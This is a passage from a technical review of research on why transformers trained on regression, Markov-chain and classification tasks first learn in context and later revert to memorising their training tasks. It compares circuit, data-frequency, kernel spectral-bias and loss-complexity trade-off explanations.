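Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in a richer network, with attention and a feedforward block in each of its two layers, trained on the Markov chain task of Park and colleagues. Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total that later blocks read, so one can draw the network as a graph with an edge from each block to every later one. One edge at a time, they replaced what passed along it with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The edges that mattered form the circuit. With minor adjustments, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

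The generalising circuit is an induction head that counts pairs. In the sequence ABABABA, for example, each position in layer 1 attends to the symbol before it, so each B carries the information that it followed an A. In layer 2, the final A attends to all positions that followed an A and averages the symbols there. All three are Bs, so the circuit predicts B.

The memorising circuit works differently. Its three steps are to encode, pool and decode:

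$$\varphi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \text{prediction}=\psi(s_n,\varphi).$$

Layer 1 turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda$. Attention in layer 2 averages these vectors over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call this average, $\varphi$, a task vector because it identifies the chain that generated the sequence. The layer 2 feedforward block $\psi$ then combines $\varphi$ with the current symbol $s_n$ to produce the probabilities for the next symbol.

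The circuit needs the feedforward block in layer 1 because the encoding has to be nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were the sum of one vector per symbol, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs. The circuit could not then distinguish a chain that produces ABABABAB from one that produces AABBAABB.

The best evidence for this reading comes from an experiment in which Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence of one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. The task vectors also became more informative about the chain during training. A further test suggested that they encode how probable each training chain is given the prompt, rather than the pair counts. Those probabilities are the weights $p_i$ in the memorising predictor, so here the formula seems to describe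 part of the network's workings as well as its output.

The generalising and memorising circuits share the step in which each position attends to the symbol before it, but they differ in layer 2. In the network of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, layer 2 stays the same and layer 1 changes. Circuits can evidently share parts in more than one way, and the independence that Nguyen and Reddy found may be partly due to their network, in which copying and memory can develop in separate places.

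### The race that sets the lower threshold

The network forms an induction head only above about 94 chains, which is $T_1^*$, the lower of the two boundaries Gibson and colleagues described. The time to form one hardly depends on $T$, while memorising takes longer as $T$ grows, so the induction head forms first once $T$ is large enough.

Gibson and colleagues explain the sharp boundary by describing the output as a mixture of two circuits, $\theta\hat\pi_a+(1-\theta)\hat\pi_b$. Training raises $\theta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$. Each circuit's training signal is scaled by its share of the mixture, so at $\theta=0.9$ circuit $b$ receives only a tenth of the full signal. A small early lead can therefore grow into a large one, even for a circuit that would eventually have been the worse of the two. With 94 chains and 64 different sets of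 starting weights, the networks either formed an induction head early or did not form one within 50,000 steps.

Two interventions support this account. In one, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the previous-symbol attention in layer 1, which the induction head relies on, without changing how the network computes its predictions. This roughly doubled the threshold. In the other, they gave the feedforward block of layer 2 the identity of the chain each sequence came from, which sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold.

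The slowing experiment is stronger evidence about speed than supplying the identity of the chain, which also removes part of the work that memorising requires. Slowing left the network's size, the training data and the losses of both predictors unchanged, so a pure capacity limit would have stayed the same. The threshold in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would also have stayed the same, unless they treated the intervention as a change in the network's biases and refitted the parameters.

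Gibson and colleagues also studied why the induction head takes time to form, using a simplified transformer with only a few parameters. As in Nguyen and Reddy's task, small statistical accidents start the process. A random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the symbol it has just left, which pushes layer 1 towards attending to the previous symbol. When they removed this tendency by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, layer 1's attention to the previous symbol grew more slowly at first. Their theory predicts the formation time well for simple training methods but not for more sophisticated ones.

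The speeds explain why a model above $T_1^*$ generalises first, but its later reversion depends on the lower loss of memorising, as in the trade-off explanation. (Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper boundary to limits on what the network can store.)

### How often the model has seen each item

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the competition through the data instead of through circuits. (This is Bryan Chan's group, not the one that devised the character task in 2022.) The paper's model has a memory, which keeps a separate answer for each possible query, and a copying predictor, which averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples similar to the query. A gate sets how much each contributes.

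The memory is poor for items it has rarely seen. With $C$ possible labels and $n$ sightings of an item, its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n} .$$

For ten labels, this comes to 1.04 after 10 sightings, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The copying predictor does not improve in this way, because some of its attention always goes to irrelevant labels. With eight examples in the prompt, half of them irrelevant, and Chan and colleagues' illustrative values for the other settings, its loss cannot fall below about 0.13, and memory overtakes it after roughly 200 sightings.

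This gives a simple account of reversion. Early in training, the model has seen each item only a few times, so the prompt is more reliable than its memory. As it sees an item more often, its memory of that item becomes more reliable than the prompt. The change happens item by item, so a model can answer from memory for common items while still using the prompt for rare ones. Adding training tasks delays the change because each task comes up less often.

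The account supposes that the gate favours whichever predictor would do better on unseen data, but training never shows the gate that error. Chan and colleagues fill this gap with an argument about regret:

1. The model predicts the answer to each new prompt before it updates its weights on it. Each loss is therefore a fair sample of the error on unseen data.
2. Regret is the model's total loss so far, minus the total loss of the best fixed settings one could have picked with hindsight.
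3. For simple enough problems, gradient methods keep regret growing no faster than the square root of the number of prompts. A regret of 100 after 10,000 prompts is 0.01 per prompt, and a regret of 1,000 after a million prompts is 0.001.
4. With hindsight, the best gate relies entirely on the predictor with the lower total loss for the input in question. Since average regret shrinks towards zero, the learned gate does almost as well as that one.
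5. The memory's average regret shrinks too. In the long run, the model's average loss cannot stay above that of the best possible memory. If copying has a higher loss than this, the gate has to move away from it.

The argument is sound for their model but does not transfer easily to a transformer, which has no separate gate and whose training problem is not simple in the sense the argument requires. Their gate also has its own setting for every distinct prompt, and the bound on its regret grows with the number of distinct prompts. If no prompt recurs, as in the regression experiments, the bound grows as fast as the number of prompts and provides no useful guarantee. The argument then needs a gate that treats similar prompts alike, as a real network presumably does.

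Chan and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers with ten classes of noisy vectors, five of which supplied 90% of the queries. In-context learning disappeared as the number of training prompts grew, and disappeared at a smaller number for the common classes. With 95 rare classes instead of five, it persisted at larger amounts of data. These experiments mostly compare models trained on different amounts of data for the same number of steps, so they do not follow a single model as it reverts.

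Chan and colleagues followed individual training runs on Omniglot characters. In-context learning appeared for the 1,603 rare characters and then faded within 100,000 steps, by which time the model had seen each of them about 200 times. It had seen each of the 20 common characters that many times within the first few hundred steps, and it never learned to use the prompt for them.

### Cases in which in-context learning persists

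If reversion occurs because memory becomes more accurate than the prompt, it should not occur when memory stays less accurate. Chan and colleagues confirmed this by making the vectors in their artificial classes much noisier. Memory then never became reliable, and in-context learning lasted even with the largest data set.

Label noise can favour either copying or memory, depending on whether the labels in the prompt and the answer flip together. Suppose that each item has a usual label, which flips with probability $p$. If one flip applies to both the prompt and the answer, copying is always right and memory is wrong with probability $p$. If the two flip independently, memory is still wrong with probability $p$, but copying is wrong when exactly one of them flips, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. For $p=0.1$, the error rates are 10% for memory and 18% for copying, so memory should win.

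The theory is least informative when both strategies can solve the task perfectly. Chan and colleagues trained models for millions of steps on prompts that always contained a relevant example. With artificial classes and one example per prompt, in-context learning did not decline. With Omniglot and two examples, it weakened after a few million steps but did not vanish. They suggest that an irrelevant example in the prompt makes copying harder, but they could not measure which strategy was better in the end.

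One result contradicts the theory, because relative accuracy cannot have been the only cause of forgetting in that experiment. With very noisy Omniglot images, a model trained to rely on memory never did better than one trained to use the prompt, yet the ordinary model still lost in-context learning as the data grew.

### Reversion without induction heads

Wurgaft and colleagues object that circuit explanations are too specific. In the character and classification tasks, researchers attribute in-context learning to induction heads, and its decline to those heads playing a smaller role. But Wurgaft and colleagues found the same reversion in their urn task, with a one-layer transformer that never forms an induction head. They argue that an explanation should cover both cases, and propose the trade-off between loss and complexity as the common cause.

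They are right that induction heads cannot be essential, but the second explanation does not require them to be. Nguyen and Reddy's network also has just one layer. Each item and its label arrive as a single unit, so one attention layer can match the query to an item and copy its label. Their theory needs one computation that generalises and another that memorises, learned at different speeds, whichever components carry them out.

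Gibson and colleagues' work suggests what these computations might be for urns. Their Markov chain models begin by counting single symbols, which is all the urn task requires. An attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feedforward block turns the average into a prediction. In the corresponding memorising circuit, feedforward blocks use the same average to retrieve a stored chain. A one-layer transformer has both components, so it could implement a version of each circuit. This remains a conjecture about the urn models, because Wurgaft and colleagues did not trace the circuits in them.

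Gibson and colleagues also showed that a network can generalise from pairs without an induction head. They forced attention in layer 2 to spread evenly over the sequence, which prevented the matching step. When the network's internal vectors had about 100 entries, enough to hold a whole $10\times10$ table, the usual four stages still appeared. The encode, pool and decode circuit now generalised as well.

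This defence weakens the explanation. If the same components first generalise and then memorise, it is less clear that two circuits are competing at all. And if any two behaviours count as two circuits, the explanation only restates that one behaviour appears before the other. It adds something only where researchers measure or change the speeds separately, as Nguyen and Reddy did by training feedforward blocks alone and Gibson and colleagues did by slowing one part of the induction head. A comparable test for the urn task would be to slow the learning of stored urns, without changing either predictor's loss, and check whether the reversion comes later by the predicted amount.

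The two explanations may be compatible. Wurgaft and colleagues describe circuit studies as complementary and think the trade-off drives the competition. Gautam Reddy co-authored their paper and the two circuit studies by Nguyen and Gibson. A combined account would still have to explain why starting weights and learning speeds can change the outcome when the loss and complexity of both solutions stay the same.

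## Third explanation: generalisation as incomplete memorisation

Turnbull and Simon argue that ridge regression is roughly an unfinished version of dMMSE, whereas the trade-off and circuit explanations treat the two as separate solutions, one of which replaces the other. In Turnbull and Simon's account, a model that generalises has learned only the simplest parts of the memorising predictor, and those parts also work on new tasks. The reversion occurs when the model learns the rest.

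### A straight line through two training tasks

The one-dimensional example with training tasks at $-1$ and $+1$ shows how an incomplete fit can generalise. Let $b=\sum_j y_jx_j$, the sum over the prompt of each output times its input. With these two tasks, the dMMSE formula simplifies to

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\tanh(b/\sigma^2),$$

an S-shaped curve that is almost $-1$ when $b$ is clearly negative and almost $+1$ when it is clearly positive. The prompt with the single example $x=1$, $y=0.4$ has $b=0.4$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, the curve gives 0.92, as before.

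Suppose that prompts have ten examples with standard normal inputs, and that a learner can fit only a straight line. In the training prompts, $b$ averages 10 for the task $+1$ and $-10$ for the task $-1$, and the line with the lowest squared error is about $0.082b$. At $b=10$ the line gives 0.82, a little below the correct value of 1. For a new task at 0.4, $b$ averages 4. The line then gives 0.33, which is fairly close, while dMMSE gives 1.0. If the learner then moves from the line to the S-shaped curve, it gets better at the two training tasks and worse at the new one.

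### How kernel regression learns

Turnbull and Simon turn this idea into a theory by studying kernel regression, a method simple enough that one can calculate what it learns and when. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new case from its similarity to the training cases:

$$f(z)=\sum_i \alpha_i K(z,z_i).$$

Here each case $z$ is a whole prompt, written as one long list of numbers. The kernel $K$ is a formula for the similarity of two prompts, and training sets the multipliers $\alpha_i$ so that the predictions fit the known answers. A neural network can also change how it represents its inputs, called feature learning, but kernel regression cannot because $K$ is fixed.

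A kernel builds its predictions out of basic functions, its eigenfunctions. If one averages an eigenfunction over the data, using the kernel as weights, the result is the same function multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Kernel regression learns about the share

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\zeta}$$

of each component of the target, where $\zeta$ falls as the number of training prompts grows. When $\zeta=0.1$, it has learned 91% of a component with $\lambda=1$ but only 9% of one with $\lambda=0.01$. When $\zeta=0.001$, it has learned 99.9% and 91%. This tendency to learn components with large eigenvalues first is spectral bias. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) calculates learning curves from it and finds that they match experiments well even with few samples.

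For regression prompts, Turnbull and Simon find that the eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the prompt's numbers, and that the eigenvalue drops as the degree rises. (The degree is how many of those numbers a term multiplies together.) The kernel therefore learns low-degree terms first. They only sketch a proof, but their predicted eigenvalues very closely matched the ones they computed numerically for four kinds of kernel.

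### Why the higher-degree terms are specific to the training tasks

Cumulants link degree to memorising. They describe the shape of a distribution in increasing detail. The first is the mean, and the second is the covariance, which measures how far the tasks spread in each direction. The third measures skewness, or lopsidedness, and the fourth measures kurtosis, or how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. Each cumulant leaves out whatever the lower ones already determine.

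In one dimension, the cumulants are the coefficients $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ in

$$\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{tw}=\kappa_1t+\kappa_2\frac{t^2}{2!}+\kappa_3\frac{t^3}{3!}+\cdots .$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the left-hand side is exactly $\mu t+vt^2/2$, so all cumulants beyond the second are zero. The two tasks $-1$ and $+1$ have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal, but their fourth cumulant is $-2$. Any finite list of tasks drawn from a normal distribution has some skewness and kurtosis by chance. Each entry of these cumulants shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of tasks $T$ roughly halves it.

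A polynomial term's contribution to dMMSE depends on its average product with the right answer over the training data. When the inputs are standard normal, $y_jx_j$ equals the task vector $w$ on average. For a term that uses two such products, the average product with the right answer therefore involves three copies of $w$, two from the term and one from the right answer, so the term's contribution depends on the skewness of the training tasks. Even-degree terms contribute nothing, by symmetry.

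| Degree | What the term combines with the final input | Statistic of the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | mean |
| 3 | one product $y_jx_j$ | covariance |
| 5 | two products | skewness |
| 7 | three products | kurtosis |

Ridge regression comes from a normal prior, which has no skewness or excess kurtosis, so it lacks the corresponding terms. Those terms appear in dMMSE only because of the particular $T$ tasks the experimenter happened to draw. Past degree three, the two predictors share only some smaller corrections for the prompt's limited length.

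This statement also has an exact version that does not involve polynomials. Replacing the list of training tasks in dMMSE with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression that uses the list's mean and covariance instead of the original prior's.

### The three phases

With more and more training prompts, kernel regression goes through three phases:

1. It learns the mean $\mu$ of the training tasks and predicts with that vector, whatever the examples in the prompt are.
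2. It learns the degree-three term, which reads the task off the prompt. For standard normal inputs, its estimate becomes approximately
$$\hat w=\mu+\frac{1}{k+d+1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_jx_j-k\mu\Big).$$
The bracket averages $k(w-\mu)$, so the estimate moves from the mean towards the task in the prompt, even if that task is new.
3. It learns higher-degree terms, which pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. This lowers the error on training tasks and usually raises it on new ones.

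If the mean is zero, the average estimate in the second phase is $\frac{k}{k+d+1}w$, so the degree-three term captures a fraction $\frac{k}{k+d+1}$ of the generalising solution. This fraction is 0.625 for 15 examples in eight dimensions and 0.96 for 96 examples in three. Noise lowers it slightly by adding $\sigma^2$ to the denominator. The fraction is below one because the inputs are random, so the sum $\sum_j y_jx_j$ mixes some of each entry of $w$ into the others. Ridge regression undoes the mixing with the matrix $(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$, which it computes from the inputs in the prompt. The degree-three term has to use the same multiplier for all prompts, and the best such multiplier shrinks the estimate towards zero.

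This shortfall is larger than "approximately ridge regression" suggests. With 15 examples, eight dimensions and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the squared error of the degree-three estimate is still about 38% of the error from always guessing zero, compared with about 4% for ridge regression. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues came much closer to ridge regression than this estimate does. Turnbull and Simon identify a degree-five term that would raise the captured share from 0.625 to 0.84, and they conjecture that networks with feature learning acquire it early when the tasks have little skewness. For transformers, the exact version of the claim is more plausible. In that version, they first use the mean and covariance of the training tasks, by whatever computation, and only later the finer details.

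### Kernels and random features

Ordinary kernels are a slow way to test the theory. About $k^2d^2/2$ products of two prompt numbers have larger eigenvalues than the degree-three term, so the kernel has to fit them first, even though they don't help predict the answer. Turnbull and Simon therefore built a kernel that leaves out most of these useless terms. They trained it on 16 tasks in five dimensions, with seven examples per prompt. Its errors on training tasks and new tasks followed the predicted curves up to 50,000 prompts, the most they tried. The theory predicts the return to dMMSE beyond that point, so the experiment supports the account of how the kernel comes to generalise but does not show it reverting.

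Turnbull and Simon then used random-feature networks, which approximate kernel regression but can process far more data. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that such a network has a hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. They trained networks with 8,192 random features on eight four-dimensional tasks, using about 3.4 billion prompts of five examples each.

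These networks did revert. Their error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's between about 100,000 and a million prompts, as they learned the degree-three term, and was lowest when they had fully learned it. After about 10 million prompts, the error rose again. The researchers also measured how much of each term the networks' predictions contained, and the rise coincided with the growth of the degree-five term. This is the most direct evidence for the theory, because it links the reversion to the part of dMMSE that should cause it.

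Another experiment shows that a model can generalise from only four tasks. Turnbull and Simon adjusted four tasks in three dimensions to have a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction, which makes them the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each prompt had 96 examples. After about a million prompts, the network began to infer the task from the examples, and it became nearly perfect on new tasks. It showed no sign of memorising in close to a billion prompts.

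Turnbull and Simon expect the network to memorise even four well-chosen tasks eventually. A tetrahedron is skewed, so dMMSE still has terms for the network to learn. The long prompts probably delay this. With 96 examples for three unknown numbers, ridge regression is already almost exactly right on the training tasks, so memorising them would hardly reduce the loss. The result comes from a single run.

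They also trained random-feature networks on lists of 1 to 1,024 tasks in eight dimensions. With up to four tasks, the networks did about as badly on new tasks as dMMSE, and they kept improving as the list grew to about 64 tasks. This is partly because a list of $T$ tasks can spread out from its mean in at most $T-1$ directions, and the degree-three term recovers nothing in the other directions. Covering all eight dimensions therefore takes at least nine tasks. This may be why the transformers of Panwar and colleagues never improved much on new tasks when trained on only two to eight tasks. The experiment cannot show how the length of the list affects the reversion, however, because Turnbull and Simon stopped training once the networks came close to the predicted best error on new tasks.

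### Do transformers learn in the same order?

Kernel regression learns low-degree terms first because its kernel never changes. A transformer changes its features during training, so it might learn in a different order.

Research on other networks suggests that this order is common. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports that networks use simple statistics of their inputs before finer ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on artificial ones that matched each class only in its low-order statistics, such as the mean and covariance of the pixels. Early in training, the classifiers often recognised these pictures. Accuracy peaked first on pictures that matched only in first-order statistics and later on those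 that also matched in second-order statistics, then declined on both, often to below chance. As in the reversion, the networks gained an ability and then lost it as they began to use more detail.

*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) finds the same order in two-layer networks, which go through long plateaus before they learn the higher cumulants. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds it in image generators. Both results are only indirect support, because they concern statistics of the inputs that a network receives, whereas a regression model never receives the task vectors and has to infer them. The cause of the order is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks are biased towards patterns that are especially common in their data, and that those patterns tend to be simple.

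Turnbull and Simon therefore tested transformers by changing the shape of the list of tasks without changing its length. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with 16 examples per prompt. They used three kinds of list, all with a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction. The first kind was otherwise an ordinary random draw. They built the other two from 128 vectors and their negatives, which removes all skewness, and adjusted the vectors numerically to reduce the kurtosis in one kind and remove it in the other.

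| List of 256 tasks | Skewness | Overall size of the fourth cumulant | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | by chance | 5.2 to 5.7 | generalises, then reverts |
| Reduced kurtosis | none | 2.4 | generalises for longer, then starts to revert |
| No kurtosis | none | below 0.002 | generalises until the end of training |

The number of tasks was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, not on how many there are. In ordinary experiments the two increase together, because a longer random list resembles the normal distribution more closely.

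The cleanest comparison is between the lists with reduced kurtosis and those with none, because the ordinary lists differ from both in skewness too. A symmetric list with its full kurtosis would have separated the effects of skewness and kurtosis. The runs were also fairly short, at 300,000 steps of 64 prompts, or about 19 million prompts. Raventós and colleagues and Panwar and colleagues used 128 million. The lists without kurtosis still differ from a normal distribution in their higher cumulants, so the theory predicts that the model would eventually memorise them.

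Even so, this result does not fit easily with Wurgaft and colleagues' version of the trade-off explanation. One can describe a symmetric list by giving 128 vectors and adding "and their negatives", so its shortest description is about half as long as that of an ordinary list. By that measure, models should memorise symmetric lists sooner, unless doing so also reduces training loss by less, but they memorised them later. Polynomial degree, or the order of the cumulants, may be a better measure of simplicity for a network than program length.

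### Does the reversion need separate circuits?

Reversion does not require separate circuits for reading the prompt and retrieving stored tasks. The random-feature networks also generalise and then revert, although their hidden features are random and fixed, so training cannot build two such circuits. The same output weights combine the same features throughout training.

This result about random features does not show that transformers lack separate circuits for generalising and memorising. Gibson and colleagues traced different circuits for the two in transformers trained on Markov chains. But their encode, pool and decode circuit can do both jobs, and in a small network with only those steps, what it did depended on the number of training chains. The network memorised the chains when trained on few, even when its task vector had room for a whole table of transition probabilities, and generalised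 almost perfectly when trained on very many.

Attention is not essential for in-context learning either. *MLPs Learn In-Context* (2024) shows that plain feedforward networks can learn regression and classification tasks from the prompt about as well as transformers with the same compute. Feature learning does seem to make in-context learning more efficient. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two small attention models on nonlinear regression. One applies a fixed nonlinear transformation to the inputs, and the other learns a nonlinear function of the attention layer's output. The second typically needed fewer training prompts to reach a low error, but the first could do better on the training tasks when there were few of them and training was long enough.

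Some of the evidence for competing circuits has no counterpart in the kernel theory. Kernel regression has only one solution for a given kernel, ridge setting and set of training prompts, so its starting point cannot matter. But when Nguyen and Reddy trained transformers near the threshold between memorising and copying, the random starting weights determined which of the two a network learned. Gibson and colleagues changed the outcome by slowing down one part of the generalising circuit, and a kernel has no such parts.

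The two views also differ on what is left after a model has reverted. In the kernel theory, the model keeps the degree-three term and adds other terms to it. In the character-labelling network of Singh and colleagues, the first layer stops doing what in-context learning requires. The partial recovery that Bernstein and colleagues achieved in regression models without retraining fits the kernel theory better, because it suggests that the general solution was still partly there. What is left may well differ between tasks.

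### How far the theory reaches

Turnbull and Simon derive their results only for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Their formula for learning curves also fails when the tasks have a single dimension, so the full theory does not cover the straight-line example, though the example illustrates the idea. Memorising is very slow with fixed features. Even in the small problem with 16 tasks, their predicted curves extend to $10^{12}$ prompts, and the random-feature networks reached the last phase only in a still smaller problem. For realistic sizes, the evidence about memorising comes from the transformers with altered kurtosis.

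They believe that low-degree parts of the memorising solution also explain generalisation in other kinds of in-context learning, but they do not try to prove it. The urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues looks like a promising test. For prompts of a given length, its generalising predictor is a straight-line function of the counts, while its memorising predictor is a curve that bends towards the proportions of the nearest training urn. It is much less clear what the low-degree terms would be for character labelling, because the labels are arbitrary and the model has to learn how to compare images.

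## Whether enough training tasks make generalisation permanent

In these experiments, models trained on enough distinct tasks generalise until the end of the run. Raventós and colleagues argue that these models would keep generalising however long training continued. They expect unlimited training to produce a sharp transition at their threshold number of tasks, with models below it ending at dMMSE and models above it ending at ridge regression.

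For any finite number of training tasks $T$, dMMSE has a slightly lower training loss than ridge regression, so a model can always reduce its loss by memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that adding tasks only delays the switch from generalising to memorising. Gibson and colleagues think that enough tasks prevent it, because a network can store only a limited number of them.

### Longer runs above the threshold

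Raventós and colleagues tested whether models above the threshold would revert if they trained for longer. They used their small four-layer model, whose threshold lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and gave it eight times as much data by doubling the batch size and quadrupling the number of steps to 2 million. The threshold did not move, and models above it kept getting closer to ridge regression. Their learning curves looked much like that of a model trained on a new task in every prompt.

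Models above the threshold did not turn back towards dMMSE during the 2-million-step runs. They would have done so if the turning point had kept moving later in proportion to $T^{0.47}$, as it did below the threshold.

Raventós and colleagues also compared their networks by averaging the weights of two at a time, which usually gives a poor network unless the two have found closely related solutions. When they averaged a network trained on at least about 8,192 tasks with one trained on unlimited tasks, the training loss rose only a little, but with fewer tasks it rose a lot. The networks trained on many tasks had therefore found nearly the same solution as networks with no fixed list of tasks to memorise. This doesn't show that they would keep that solution with further training, since a model that later reverts might give the same result if tested when it is closest to ridge regression.

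In the long runs, the learning rate peaked at step 250,000 and then fell steadily to zero, so the models became less and less able to change. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### Getting closer to both predictors at once

Wurgaft and colleagues object that a transformer can drift towards dMMSE even while its distance to ridge regression shrinks. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer still generalised after 100,000 steps. It was getting closer to both predictors, but it was approaching dMMSE faster, so the score they use for memorising kept rising.

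An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the squared distance between the two predictors is 1. Early on, the model's squared distance is 0.5 from ridge regression and 1.4 from dMMSE, which gives a score of 0.05. Later the squared distances are 0.3 and 1.0, and the score is 0.15. The model is now closer to ridge regression, but it has also gone from 5% to 15% of the way along the line from ridge regression to dMMSE. Both distances fell because the model's errors unrelated to the difference between the predictors shrank. These errors add the same amount to both squared distances, so they cancel in the score.

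The objection is sound, but Wurgaft and colleagues overstate it by calling it a "refutation". Lists of 256 and 512 tasks are well below even the small model's threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, so the drift could be absent at 32,768 tasks. It could also stop partway, as it did in some of Wurgaft and colleagues' runs at a constant learning rate. They expect every model to eventually start moving away from ridge regression, as their model with 64 tasks did, but they are extrapolating when they apply this to long lists.

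### How long a postponed reversion would take

Their formula gives an estimate of the delay. The model is halfway between the predictors when the evidence for memorising, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L$, equals the complexity penalty, which happens after

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\text{penalty}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

training steps. A longer list raises the penalty and usually lowers $\Delta L$, the loss advantage of memorising, and the exponent magnifies the combined effect.

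With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$, a penalty of 10 and a loss advantage of 0.01, $N^*=(10/0.01)^2$, or 1 million steps. If a longer list doubles the penalty to 20 and halves the advantage to 0.005, $N^*$ becomes $(20/0.005)^2$, or 16 million steps. Three more such changes would raise it to about 65 billion.

Wurgaft and colleagues point out that $N^*$ can approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give similar answers. The advantage never reaches exactly zero for a finite list of tasks, but a delay of billions of steps would be permanent in practice.

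This also weakens the evidence from the longer runs. If $N^*$ grew as the fourth root of $T$, for example, eight times as much training would raise the number of tasks at which models revert by a factor of only $8^{1/4}\approx1.7$. Raventós and colleagues located their threshold only to within a factor of two, so they could easily have missed such a shift.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the prediction on their urn task. They trained models on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, on 256 urns for 2 million and on 512 urns for 10 million. The time to the halfway point grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, as the formula predicts, and the predicted times were close to the observed ones for most of the range.

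The last two reversions came later than predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues link the delay to the learning rate, which they lowered gradually in these runs. They borrowed the idea from annealing, in which a random search is more likely to find the best solution if its random movements decrease slowly. But the effect faded in long runs, and the move towards memorising slowed down. The formula therefore underestimated how long generalisation lasts in the runs most relevant to whether it is permanent. Using the formula for much longer lists is risky because it might predict a late reversion that never happens.

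### Signs of a second threshold

Gibson and colleagues found a slowdown that looks more like a limit. In their Markov chain models, they measured the time from the formation of the induction head, when the model starts to generalise from pairs, to the moment its training loss first fell below that of the generalising predictor. The loss can fall that low only if the model has memorised something. As the number of chains grew, this time increased roughly as

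$$\frac{1}{(T_2^*-T)^{2}},$$

with $T_2^*$ at about 7,000 chains. (This is separate from the lower threshold of about 94 chains, below which no induction head forms.) Halving the distance to $T_2^*$ makes the generalising period four times as long. By this formula, it would be four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500, and 100 times as long with 6,650. At 7,000 it would become infinite.

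Their second estimate comes from counting memorised chains. A chain counted as memorised if the model's loss on it was lower than the generalising predictor's by more than 0.001, which is about how much the difference varies by chance in models trained on unlimited chains. The share of memorised chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they fitted that curve to estimate the final share. With more than about 256 training chains, the estimated final share was below 100%, and it fell as the number of chains grew. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

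The two estimates roughly agree, but both extrapolate beyond the data. The power law has several adjustable parameters, and each point is the median of only four runs. The straight line also assumes that the memorised share can reach zero, which requires additional chains to interfere with those the network could otherwise have stored. If the network had room for a fixed number of chains, the share would shrink in proportion to $1/T$ and never reach zero. Gibson and colleagues present $T_2^*$ as a hypothesis, and note that the training loss of a generalising model keeps falling slowly, so the model may yet memorise.

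### What might stop a network from memorising

In the Markov chain task, the limit probably does not arise because the memorising and generalising predictors become alike. Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses of the ideal predictors and found that these changed little over a wide range of $T$, with the memorising predictor's loss still lower. They therefore suspect that the transformer cannot implement the memorising predictor well enough for long lists of tasks.

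To find the weakest part of the memorising circuit, they built a smaller network with only its encode, pool and decode steps. This network receives the pairs directly and averages them without attention, so it can't form an induction head. They varied the size of the task vector (the average that identifies the chain) and the depth of the encoder and decoder, and looked for the number of training chains at which the network stopped beating the generalising predictor on those chains.

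| Change to the small network | Effect on the number of chains at the limit |
|---|---|
| Encoder with two hidden layers instead of one | almost none |
| Decoder with one hidden layer instead of two | about ten times lower |
| Larger task vector, up to about 100 entries | rises roughly exponentially |

The bottleneck therefore seems to be retrieving the right table of probabilities for each chain, since the network can tell the chains apart fairly easily.

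The experiment is good evidence that network design affects how many chains a model can memorise in practice, but weaker evidence for the figure of 7,000. With a decoder of one hidden layer, the same depth as the transformer's, the small network reached its limit at only hundreds of chains. Each run was also limited to 400,000 steps, so a network that failed might have succeeded with more training. A deeper decoder could raise the limit by learning faster, by storing more, or both.

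### How a limit and a delay could both exist

The capacity and postponement accounts are compatible. Carroll and colleagues observe that dMMSE can compete with ridge regression only if the network can approximate dMMSE well enough to get a lower loss. Every network must lose this ability beyond some number of tasks. A small model could then generalise permanently on a list of tasks that a larger model would eventually memorise.

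One can put this into the formula for $N^*$ by replacing the advantage of the ideal memorising predictor with that of the best version the network can achieve. If this smaller advantage falls to zero at $T_2^*$ in a straight line, then close to the limit

$$N^*\propto (T_2^*-T)^{-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} .$$

For $\alpha=0.5$ the exponent is $-2$, the value Gibson and colleagues found. The match is only suggestive, because 0.5 is an invented value and Wurgaft and colleagues have not fitted their formula to Markov chains. The calculation still shows that, when a network's capacity is finite, the trade-off between loss and complexity can produce a power law with a limit.

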